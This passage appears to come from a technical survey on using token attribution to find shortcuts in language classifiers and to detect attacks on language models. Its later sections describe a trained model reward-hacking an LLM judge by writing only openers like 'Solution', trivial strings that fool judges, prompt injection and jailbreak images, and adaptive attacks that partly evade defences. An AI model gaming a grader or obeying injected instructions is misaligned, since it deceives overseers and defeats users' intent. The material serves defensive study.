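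Eisenstein then wrote a small grammar that generates such sentences, and worked out when no part of a sentence would be informative by itself. Pizza and sushi would have to get equally good reviews, and exactly half of both the positive and the negative sentences would have to contain a negation. Real text will almost never meet these conditions, even if the people who collected it were unbiased. Perfectly balanced negation also creates the opposite problem, because "delicious" then appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, although replacing it with "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment each time. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can identify the harmful correlations, such as knowing that changing the actors' names in a film review should not change its sentiment.

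For an audit, Eisenstein's position is more useful, because under the stricter definition "excellent" is as suspect as "Friday". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the distinction more exact with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the right label would change if another fitting word replaced this one.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would produce the label in question.

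A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" can be necessary without being sufficient. One of their examples pairs "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" with "The differential will not grow". The sentences contradict each other, but a reader couldn't tell that without the "not". The word isn't sufficient, because plenty of sentences that contain it contradict nothing.

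A high attribution score for "not" therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is faulty. The model would be faulty if it predicted a contradiction whenever "not" appeared, regardless of the other words. The 2021 audit that counted negations among BERT's suspicious words probably included some cases where BERT correctly relied on them.

### Counting how often a word goes with a label

A count can show whether a correlation is likely to be an accident. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions. If a word appears in n texts and a share p of them are positive, then with two equally common labels

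z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

This is the distance between the observed share and an even split, measured in standard errors.

Suppose "Friday" appears in 100 reviews, 90 of them positive. Then z = 0.4/0.05 = 8, which is far too large to be luck. If the word appears in only 8 reviews, 7 of them positive, the positive share is nearly the same, but z = 0.375/0.177 ≈ 2.1.

A z of 2.1 for "Friday" is unremarkable when thousands of words are being tested. If a word unrelated to sentiment appears in eight reviews, there is a 3.5% chance that at least seven of them are positive. Among 10,000 such words, about 350 would have at least seven positive reviews by chance, and another 350 would have at least seven negative ones.

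Gardner and colleagues allow for this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. They applied it to the 28,000 words of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, with an error rate of 1%, so a word needs a z of about 5 to count as significant. With two labels, z cannot exceed √n, so a word in fewer than 25 texts cannot reach that threshold even if all of them have the same label.

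With 90 positive reviews out of 100, the pattern almost certainly holds across the website, so a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. With only 7 out of 8, the pattern may well disappear in the next batch of reviews, in which case the model has overfitted in the strict sense.

A low z does not prove that a pattern is accidental, because real shortcuts can be rare. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted four actors' names in 24 reviews each, all in one class, z was 4.9, just below the threshold, but two of the names lowered accuracy by about 15 points. To settle a doubtful case, the tester can collect new reviews from the same source and count how many of those containing the word are positive. If 36 out of 40 new "Friday" reviews are positive, the pattern is systematic, but if only 21 are, the original 7 out of 8 was probably luck.

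The statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a correlation, so even a weak correlation can have a high z if the word is common. A word in 10,000 reviews, 54% of them positive, also has a z of 8. To test whether such mild correlations affect models, Gardner and colleagues gave classifiers single words as input. For SNLI, the predicted probability of a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z for that label than for those with the lowest. For RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 points. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the models treat these words in sentences.

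Counting also cannot separate shortcuts from meaningful words, since "excellent" would have a very high z in film reviews. Nor can it show whether a particular model uses a word. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that models such as BERT can resist a shortcut by generalising from the minority of training examples that contradict it, as long as there are enough of them. The ten negative "Friday" reviews might be enough to keep such a model from relying on the word.

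Word counts can miss patterns that are spread across many different phrases. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) learned a grammar from each dataset and searched it for groups of phrases that go with one label. In the IMDB film reviews, one group contained names such as Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll, and 95.5% of the 174 reviews it appeared in were negative. Another contained lengths of time such as "90 minutes", and 76.7% of its 1,412 reviews were negative. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers grouped phrases by the label that each one already favoured.

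### Comparing influential words across datasets

A meaningful word should be useful wherever people do the same task. "Great" signals approval in reviews of films, restaurants and saucepans, while "Spielberg" is useful only for films. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, turned this idea into a search for shortcuts in BERT classifiers:

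1. Run one model on two datasets, and score each word in each dataset by the attention it receives when the model makes its prediction.
2. Rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract the word's score in the second dataset from its score in the first. A large difference makes the word a suspect.
3. Replace each suspect with near-synonyms, and measure how much accuracy changes on the texts that contained it. Drop the suspects for which it hardly changes.

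They showed the top 50 words after each step to crowd workers, who saw each word in sample sentences and said whether it determined the sentiment. If it did not, the word counted as a true shortcut:

| Dataset | Shortcuts among the most influential words | After comparing datasets | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (mostly restaurants) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
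| Amazon (kitchen goods) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing attention with integrated gradients gave similar results on the first two datasets. The confirmed shortcuts included "patio" and "pancakes" on Yelp, and "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart" on Amazon.

These percentages are easy to over-interpret. Most English words do not determine sentiment, so a random list of 50 words would also contain many "shortcuts" by this definition. The better evidence is that the confirmed words still had high influence, averaging at least 0.85 on the scale from 0 to 1.

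The comparison shows which words matter in every source and which matter in only one. It cannot distinguish overfitting from shortcuts, since neither carries over to a new source. It also wrongly flags meaningful words that are specific to one subject, such as "delicious" for restaurants and "ambitious" for films, so Wang and colleagues added the third step.

The opposite error is to miss a shortcut that both datasets share. If two websites both publish their readers' favourites on Fridays, "Friday" will seem to matter everywhere. The comparison can also miss a word if the model gives it the same weight in every text. The four-word model always gives "Friday" a weight of 3, so the word's average score per appearance would be the same in restaurant reviews. Training a second model on the restaurant reviews and comparing the two models' weights would avoid this second problem.

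### Replacing words with near-synonyms

The third step assumes that a model using a word's meaning should respond the same way to a synonym. In one Amazon review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, and in another, replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" changed it from positive to negative. Neither product has anything to do with the reviewer's opinion of the item.

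A changed prediction does not always mean that the original word was a shortcut, since the automated attacks also changed predictions by replacing meaningful words. The replacement may also produce unnatural English, as in "keep loaf I made fresh". A model can also pass the test while using a shortcut. If it has learned to favour reviews that mention any day of the week, replacing "Friday" with "Thursday" will not change its prediction.

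*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) contrasts invariance tests with sensitivity tests. An invariance test, such as swapping synonyms, changes something that should not affect the label, to check for oversensitivity. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label, to check for overstability.

Joshi and colleagues point out that changing a necessary word cannot reveal whether a model relies on it too much. Replacing "not" with "also", for example, ought to change the prediction. To find out whether the model also uses the words around "not", the tester needs texts that all contain "not" but have different correct answers.

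### Shortening the text until little is left

Removing the meaningful words also tests whether a model needs them. The reduced-vocabulary test of 2018 did this for a whole dataset. Input reduction, which Feng and colleagues introduced the same year, works on one text at a time. It deletes the word with the lowest attribution score, recomputes the scores, and repeats as long as the prediction stays the same.

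For the four-word model and the review with "excellent", "plot" and "Friday", reduction removes "plot" and then "excellent". "Friday" alone still gives a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73, so the model classifies the one-word review as positive.

Feng and colleagues tested this on three models that predate BERT, one each for reading comprehension, questions about images, and SNLI. They also tried deleting words in several orders to find the shortest text that kept the prediction. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the reading model gave the same correct answer when only the word "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, about two words of a question or sentence were enough.

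People could not do this. When crowd workers saw the shortened versions of examples that the models had answered correctly, their scores fell sharply on most tasks:

| Task | People's score, full text | People's score, shortened text |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about images | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4% | 52.7% |
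| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |

The models' answers stayed the same by design. In a separate comparison, people thought the shortened texts looked about as random as texts with randomly deleted words.

Reduction can expose overstability that a single set of scores would not show. In one question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" had the lowest score, so it was deleted first. Without it, nobody could know which team the question meant, but the model's confidence barely changed. In other cases, the problem appeared only after several deletions. The scores also changed abruptly between deletions. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, deleting one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

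However, the last surviving word is not necessarily what the model relied on in the full text. Feng and colleagues attribute the results largely to overconfidence, because the models had never been trained to be uncertain about fragments. They then trained the models further to give uncertain answers to shortened texts. Accuracy on ordinary examples changed by less than one percentage point, while the average length of the shortened reading questions rose from 2.3 words to 5.0. So little change in accuracy would be surprising if the models had depended on the original fragments to answer ordinary questions correctly.

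Input reduction separates models whose output changes when information is missing from those whose output stays the same. It cannot show whether a surviving word is a shortcut or a chance association the model overfitted to, because a word like "Friday" would survive in either case.

### Tracing a word back to training examples

An attribution for one text does not show where the model learned to use a word. Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined it with instance attribution, which scores training examples by their influence on a prediction. Their method, training-feature attribution, has three steps:

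1. Find the training examples that most influenced the prediction.
2. Find the words in those examples that account for the influence, for instance by taking the gradient of the influence score with respect to each word.
3. Count which words come up most often, or show the highlighted examples to a person.

In one illustration, a classifier labels the harmless message "yo! that's sick" as toxic. An influential training example is "shut up!", and the highlight falls on the exclamation mark, which suggests that the model has learned to treat exclamation marks as a sign of toxicity.

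On the film reviews with numerical ratings, the six combined methods put a rating among the top five words in 48% to 99% of cases. Integrated gradients alone did so in 78%, so only some of the combinations did better. Combining methods had a clearer advantage in detecting the tendency to predict that one sentence follows from another when they share most of their words, a pattern that doesn't depend on any single word. The detection rate was 32% with influential examples alone and between 38% and 81% with the combined methods.

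This test could help separate overfitting from shortcuts, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not use it for that. If the influence of "Friday" comes from three or four training reviews, overfitting is more likely. If it is spread over hundreds, the pattern is probably common in the source of the reviews. The tester could check this by deleting the most influential reviews and retraining.

The method can find a problem only if the examples under study already contain it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call building a set of such examples the biggest challenge. Exact influence scores for training examples also take a lot of computation, so they used approximations based on the last layer of BERT. Errors in either kind of attribution carry over to the combined method.

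In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) highlighted the regions of training images that influenced a prediction. They used this method to find the training examples behind particular errors, and to reveal a shortcut based on coloured patches that ordinary attribution had missed. They tested the highlights by masking parts of the training images and retraining, which is more direct than judging whether the highlights look sensible.

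### Training texts, unseen texts and memorised answers

One test for overfitting is to take the words with high attribution scores and measure how often the predictions they support are correct, first in the training texts and then in unseen texts from the same source. A large gap between the two rates suggests overfitting. This works better than comparing the attributions themselves. That comparison may expose a model that has memorised its training texts, because the model may use odd details in them that it ignores elsewhere. But an overfitted word can have the same score in both sets of texts, as "Friday" does in the four-word model, even if it no longer goes with the right label in the unseen ones.

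There is little evidence on how well such comparisons work. The nearest published result is in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025), which compares correct with incorrect predictions. For BERT, the scores in a text tended to have a negative sum when the prediction was right and a positive sum when it was wrong. This difference was almost absent in one model trained only on legal text. Because the pattern depends so much on the model, it would make a poor general test for overfitting.

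Memorising benchmark questions is an extreme form of overfitting that matters for large language models because their training data may contain those questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as the exact retrieval of a text, and distinguishes it from answers that stay the same when the form of the question changes. A simple first test is therefore to reword a question and check whether the model's answer changes.

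STIM, from *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025), is the method that makes the most use of token influence. For each token in a model's written reasoning, it finds the five prompt tokens with the highest saliency, then looks up how often these appeared with the written token in the pretraining text. A strong link suggests that the model is repeating an association from pretraining. STIM calculates similar scores for the model's earlier output and for the words just before the token. It needs word counts from the pretraining data, which many developers do not publish. A common association can also be correct, so a high score does not show that the model failed to reason.

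Other tests measure the influence of whole examples. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses one called CoDeC, which compares a model's confidence in a benchmark item with and without extra examples in the prompt. The examples usually raise confidence on unseen items but lower it on memorised ones, apparently because they disrupt recall. A benchmark's contamination score is the share of its items for which confidence falls.

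Simpler signals, such as the probability a model assigns to each token, work poorly. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which these signals did poorly at distinguishing training texts from other texts. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) tried to detect when a model answers from memory instead of from a document in its prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, token-level signals scored 0.55 to 0.60, while a method that also used the model's internal activity scored 0.71 to 0.95.

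All these tests are limited because people outside the developer usually can't check whether an item was in the training data. *LogitTrace* (2025) deals with this partly by inserting known items into training, much as other researchers planted shortcuts.

### Training the model to ignore a feature

If a model relies on a shortcut, training it not to use the feature should improve its results on data where the shortcut fails. If the feature was meaningful, the same training should make the model worse. Retraining therefore tests the diagnosis as well as repairing the model. (Switching off attention heads, as in the experiment with actors' names, tests it without retraining.)

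The simplest approach is to mask the suspected words in the training data. Wang and colleagues masked the shortcuts that people had confirmed, then tested the models on other kinds of review. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 71.5% to 72.8% for a model trained on reviews of kitchen goods, and from 73.1% to 74.1% for one trained on reviews of electronics. For a model trained on film reviews, accuracy rose by 0.3 points on kitchen goods and fell by 0.2 points on electronics. Masking the same number of random words would have shown whether even the larger gains came from removing shortcuts.

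Their experiment on gender bias shows that a smaller accuracy gap alone is not evidence of a better model. The classifier used biographies to tell surgeons from other physicians, and its training data encouraged it to use gendered words. Masking the shortcuts in training cut the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, but only because the classifier got worse for women. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 92.4% for women and from 94.0% to 93.3% for men.

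Developers can also build attribution into the training process. A 2017 method called "right for the right reasons" adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = prediction error + λ‖m ⊙ ∂f/∂x‖²

The mask m has a 1 for each feature someone has marked as irrelevant and a 0 for each relevant one. Multiplying it by the gradient, feature by feature, keeps only the gradient values for the irrelevant features, so training pushes those towards zero. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full method also penalises large parameters.

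The penalty has the same weakness as gradient attribution. In the earlier model with the redundant words "Friday" and "weekend", both gradients are zero when both words are present, so the penalty is zero too. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) therefore penalises the largest gradient found when the irrelevant features vary within a set distance. In the redundant-words model, this search would find a nonzero gradient if it could lower both inputs by more than half.

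They call their method R⁴ and tested it on IMDB reviews with a planted cue. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group of test reviews the model handles worst:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Penalty on the gradient | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| Penalty on a smoothed gradient | 74.0% | 68.6% |
| R⁴, random search for the largest gradient | 78.2% | 74.0% |
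| R⁴, guided search for the largest gradient | 86.8% | 83.0% |

After ordinary training, the model got nearly every review in one group wrong, as expected if it followed the cue even where the cue was misleading. All the penalties helped substantially. The ranking of the methods is less certain because worst-group accuracy varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 25 points.

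The study's other five datasets are images. On photographs of skin lesions, R⁴ raised worst-group accuracy from 52% to as much as 78%. In tests on images with planted cues, it still worked when only a fifth of the training examples had masks.

Someone still has to find and mark the irrelevant features before this kind of training can start. After training, a low gradient on those features is weak evidence that the model ignores them, because the training lowered that gradient directly. Accuracy on new data is a more independent check.

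*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents another method for images, which edits a trained network instead of retraining it. The method starts with a corrupted image and a clean copy, and uses integrated gradients to estimate which layer contributes most to the difference in output. It then makes a small change to that layer's weights. Yang and colleagues report that a single clean example can be enough to correct a planted trigger or a spurious correlation.

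### Repairing the data

A developer can also edit the training texts so that the suspected word no longer predicts the label. According to Gardner and colleagues, about half the edits should reverse the correct label. Suppose 90 of the 100 reviews containing "Friday" are positive, and editors rewrite all 100 but keep the word. If every edit reverses the label, 10 of the edited reviews are positive and 90 are negative, so "Friday" is correlated just as strongly as before, but now with negative reviews. If half the edits in each group reverse the label, 50 are positive and 50 are negative.

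Gardner and colleagues found this pattern in two sets of edited texts. Edits to a dataset of yes-or-no questions typically reversed the answer 43% of the time for a given word, and nearly all the significant correlations disappeared. Edits to IMDB reviews always reversed the verdict, and the edited reviews had about as many correlations as the originals. (A training set that combined the originals with the fully reversed copies would be balanced for any word that the editors left alone.)

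Removing a feature from a model's internal representations works better as a repair when the feature is irrelevant than when it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues compared a planted "!!", which is irrelevant, with the overlap between two sentences, which often helps show whether one follows from the other. Removing "!!" had little effect on accuracy, while removing overlap caused a large drop in the group of examples they were trying to help. Such a drop suggests that the feature was useful and that the model needs to learn how it combines with others.

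### Testing on shifted data

The final test uses data in which the suspected shortcut no longer works. The choice of data matters a great deal, because new data can be harder for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested two models on sentence pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence does not follow from the first. Some pairs came from MNLI, the dataset used for training, and the rest from HANS, a set that other researchers wrote to expose reliance on overlap:

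| Model | Accuracy on the MNLI pairs | Accuracy on the HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.5% | 12.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.6% | 56.2% |

The HANS results alone suggest that both models rely heavily on overlap, while the MNLI results suggest a much smaller problem. HANS also contains grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers", so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar sentences. To isolate the effect of "Friday", a tester can compare accuracy on the same reviews from the new source with and without the word. If accuracy is equally low in both versions, the model has some other difficulty with the new source.

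## Detecting and tracing attacks by the influence of their tokens

A classifier gives one output per text, and an attribution explains that output. A text generator makes a separate prediction for each token, so a tester who wants to trace a bad answer to particular input words must first choose what to explain: a single output token, the whole answer, or an action such as a bank transfer. Defences that use attribution differ in what they explain, and some attacks go undetected as a result.

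### What a claim of influence must specify

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* sets out five things that a claim of influence has to state:

- the score that the method divides up, such as a logit or a probability
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole answer
- the process that produces the text, such as writing one token after another
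- the features that can receive a share of the score

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If the attribution for "noir" is divided among all earlier tokens, most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If the French words stay fixed and the attribution is divided among only the prompt tokens, most of it goes to "black". Both attributions are correct, but the second measures only the influence of the prompt.

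The paper uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for confusing the two. A developer might trace a false claim in a summary, see high scores on the summary's own preceding words, and wrongly conclude that the source document did not contribute to the claim. The same mistake could happen after an attack. If a hidden instruction determined how an answer began, attribution for the later tokens might fall mostly on that beginning.

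In a test with 120 factual questions, integrated gradients assigned 29% of the attribution to the model's own earlier tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the standing instructions and 36% to chat-formatting tokens. Restricting attribution to the prompt changed nearly half of the five top-scoring prompt tokens. Explaining the probability instead of the logit changed the ranking about as much. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, and the shares may differ for longer answers.

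The model in this test was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. On this model, the integrated gradients scores no longer added up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. As the input moves along the path from the baseline, the model switches sub-networks, which causes jumps in the output that the slopes do not capture. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores typically missed the actual change by 47%, or by 17% when the choice of sub-networks stayed fixed. The rankings were still useful, because deleting tokens in order of score lowered the output faster than deleting them in random order for 91% of the tokens explained.

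A fair test of such an attribution changes only the features that could receive a share of the score, and measures that same score. When the attribution explains a whole answer, the test measures how likely the original answer is under the changed prompt, because a newly generated answer would be a different output.

### Shortcut words in prompt examples

People often put a few worked examples in a prompt, such as reviews with their verdicts, and the model infers the task from them without further training. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted shortcuts in such examples. They added a common word, or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every example with one label, and then to test texts with the other label. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 film reviews, with four examples in the prompt:

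| Model | Ordinary reviews | With the misleading word | With the misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 63.3% | 12.2% | 15.2% |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% | 84.3% | 68.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% | 85.3% | 58.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 69.9% |
| OPT-13B | 96.0% | 75.4% | 62.3% |

The added text did little harm by itself. Accuracy changed by less than 4 points when the text appeared only in the test reviews, and by at most about 6 when it appeared only in the examples. The models failed because they had learned the link between the added text and the label. They needed very little evidence to learn it, since in a prompt with eight examples, one example containing the shortcut did more damage than four.

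Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their results are mixed. Of the four OPT models, the largest lost the most accuracy on SST-2 but the least on product reviews with the misleading sentence.

In this study, the researchers measured attribution with a method based on LIME, masking each token of the prompt and recording how performance changed. The planted word had high importance in the misleading reviews, so attribution could help find such shortcuts. But the researchers already knew which word to look for, and they don't report a false alarm rate. The models they tested are also long obsolete.

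### Trivial strings that sway judge models

Developers use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, often as part of training. The judge reads a question, a reference answer and a response, and marks the response as correct or incorrect. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a weakness in such judges that they discovered when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct.

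They then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:". The table shows how often the judges accepted them on one set of questions from many subjects:

| Judge | Average over the ten strings | Most successful string |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
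| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The judges differed widely, and the two strongest models seldom accepted an empty answer on the first set of questions. On a second set, though, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) also reports that short strings of odd tokens can reverse a judge's yes-or-no decision.

These experiments changed the input without measuring attribution, so they don't show why a colon works. The judge may treat an opener as a sign of a good answer, which would be oversensitivity. Or it may hardly use the response at all, which would be overstability, and an attribution would then give the response a low score. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, describes judges that solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the response. Zhao and colleagues found that judges resisted the empty answers much better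 when the question was missing from their prompt, which fits the second explanation.

Retraining largely fixed the problem. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. On the second set of questions, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time when trained without the fragments and 0.1% of the time when trained with them. The retrained judge still agreed closely with human graders on real answers, so it had not simply learned to reject every answer.

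### Detecting altered texts by masking influential words

Defenders can also look for signs of an attack in the way a model processes a text. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, built a detector for the word-swapping and misspelling attacks on text classifiers. It works in four steps:

1. Rank the words of the text by gradient norm.
2. Compute an embedding for the whole text by averaging the classifier's final-layer output over all the tokens.
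3. Mask each of the 20 top-ranked words in turn, and measure how far the text's embedding moves.
4. Give the importance scores and the distances, in word order, to a small network trained to tell altered texts from ordinary ones.

The distance in step 3 is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so it is 0 if masking the word doesn't change the embedding's direction. The distance averaged 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for ordinary ones. Tuck and Verma think this is because altered texts sit close to the boundary between two labels, where the model is less stable.

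The ratio was almost as large when they masked random words (1.88, compared with 1.93 for words ranked by gradient). The whole altered text is therefore unstable, not just its influential words. Ranking still helped the detector, as these averages over three datasets and two models show:

| Attack | Accuracy with random words | Accuracy with words ranked by gradient | Accuracy of a rival detector |
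|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (word swaps) | 71% | 83% | 85% |
| TextFooler (word swaps) | 78% | 89% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 83% | 93% | 85% |

The competing detector measures how sharply the model's loss rises around the text, without ranking words. The two detectors catch the word-swap attacks about equally well.

Because half of the test texts were altered, the results understate how much false alarms would matter in use. Tuck and Verma report that a version of the detector that ranks words by integrated gradients caught 92% of the news items altered by TextFooler, and that 77% of the items it flagged were altered. These figures imply false alarms on about 27% of ordinary items. If only one item in a hundred were altered, about 97% of the flags would be false. The version with plain gradients was more accurate (89%, compared with 82%), but would have the same problem to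 a lesser degree.

Detection also got worse on attacks that the detector had not been trained on. A detector trained on misspellings had an F1 score of 0.94 on misspellings and 0.65 on BERT-Attack. The other five combinations of training and test attacks had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.92. The experiments did not include an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to keep the embedding stable.

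### Masking injected image content

Prompt injection puts instructions into material a model reads during a task, such as a web page or a picture, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce content that its safety training should prevent. Both attacks can use an image with tiny changes to its pixels. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied such images on three open models that accept pictures and text.

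The models turn an image into a sequence of tokens. When the researchers blanked out one short stretch of these tokens at a time, most of the changes had no effect on the attack, but a few made it fail. Their defence therefore scores every image token and blanks out the highest-scoring 5% before the model answers. This lowered the average success rate of one family of injection attacks to less than 2%, from between 91% and nearly 100% depending on the model.

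The difficult part was choosing what the scores should explain. The defence has to work before the model has written anything, so the obvious choice is the probability of the first output token. This fails when the attack leaves that token unchanged, for example because the harmless answer and the attacker's answer both begin with "I". The gradient of the log-probability of a token τ is

∇ log p(τ) = ∇z(τ) − Σₜ p(t) ∇z(t)

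where z(t) is the logit of token t and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model is nearly certain of τ, then p(τ) is close to 1 and the sum is almost equal to ∇z(τ). The two terms cancel. What little gradient remains is about the same as for the clean image, so it says almost nothing about the attack. This is the same flattening that made gradient times input underestimate "Friday" when the output was a probability.

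Zhang and colleagues instead use h, the list of numbers in the model's last layer from which it predicts the first token. The score of image token j is the size of the gradient of h's length:

sⱼ = ‖∇‖h‖‖

with the gradient taken with respect to that token's embedding. The idea is that h also contains information about the tokens to come. They prove that these scores rank the image tokens almost as the loss for the attacker's whole answer would, but the proof assumes that the later tokens depend on h mainly along h's own direction. The experiments are better evidence. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

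| Attack | No defence | Scores from the first token's probability | Scores from h |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token changed | Not given | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| First token unchanged | Not given | 30.9% | 24.6% |
| UltraBreak (jailbreak) | 71.5% | 13.1% | 7.9% |
| JPS (jailbreak) | 97.7% | 31.5% | 20.2% |

The last two attacks deliberately steer the beginning of the answer, so the problem also occurs in practice. The new score helps, but about a quarter of the attacks still succeed when the first token stays the same.

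The defence masks tokens in every image, so it has no false alarms in the usual sense, but it lowers performance on harmless images. One model's score on a general test of image understanding fell from 62.3 to 56.8, and its accuracy at recognising very small objects fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. These losses are hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the effect as almost nothing.

They also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked. Ordinary jailbreak images had succeeded against the defence less than 1% of the time. The best adapted attack succeeded 19% of the time with small changes to the pixels and 32% with larger ones, compared with 83% and 68% for ordinary attacks on an undefended model. An attacker who knows the defence can therefore regain some of the lost success rate, partly by spreading the influence over more tokens.

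### Attribution in a jailbreak detector

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, detect text jailbreaks from the model's confidence in the first token of its answer, which they found is often lower for a jailbreak than for a harmless prompt. Their detector puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt, softens the model's probabilities so that the top one is not close to 1 for every prompt, and flags the prompt if the top probability is below a threshold.

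Chen and colleagues use attribution to explain their method, not to detect jailbreaks. Saliency scores on Vicuna 7B, an open model, showed that the added instruction contributed more to the first token for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. They infer that a jailbreak draws the model's attention away from the instruction. Work on internal features examines more directly what happens inside a model during a jailbreak. They also tested the instruction's importance without attribution, by removing it. Against one automated attack on Vicuna 7B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.79 with the instruction and 0.16 without it. Chance is 0.5, so without the instruction the model was more confident about the jailbreaks than about the harmless prompts.

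Across four kinds of attack and six models, the detector scored between 0.75 and 0.99. It outscored GradSafe, a detector that uses the model's gradients, in all 24 comparisons, though often by only a point or two. It also needs no extra run of the model.

The detector failed against an attacker with full access to both it and the model. On Vicuna 7B, its score fell to 0.48, no better than guessing. When the attacker had prepared the prompts on a different model, the score was about 0.9. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the detection method secret, which would help only until attackers learn it.

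### Tracing an output to injected text

Sometimes the damage is already done and someone needs to find the cause. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the material it drew on included a joke from Reddit. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, developed a method for finding such a text among hundreds. It explains the probability of the whole output, and searches by repeated halving:

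1. Divide the texts into a small number of groups.
2. Score each group by how much it raises the probability of the output when added to various combinations of the other groups.
3. Keep the K highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and repeat, until every group is a single text.

The score in step 2 is a modified Shapley value. An ordinary Shapley value averages all of a text's contributions, but TracLLM averages only the largest fifth or so. A full average would dilute the contribution of a text that matters mainly when another text is present. For example, if one text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, either text contributes little to the conclusion that Alice is taller than Charlie until the other is present. A text's final score is the highest it receives from several attribution methods.

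The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment, they inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words, which they divided into 100-word passages. In another, they planted false texts in a database, from which the system retrieved 50 texts per question. Precision is the share of reported texts that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious texts that the method reported:

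| Method | Injected instruction: precision | Recall | Seconds | False texts: precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Deleting one text at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Giving the model one text at a time | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
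| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Deletion fails here for the same reason it missed "Friday" and "weekend". When the document contains five copies of an instruction, removing one leaves four, and the output stays the same. The gradient norm, which had found nearly every planted token in BERT, performed worst. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients.

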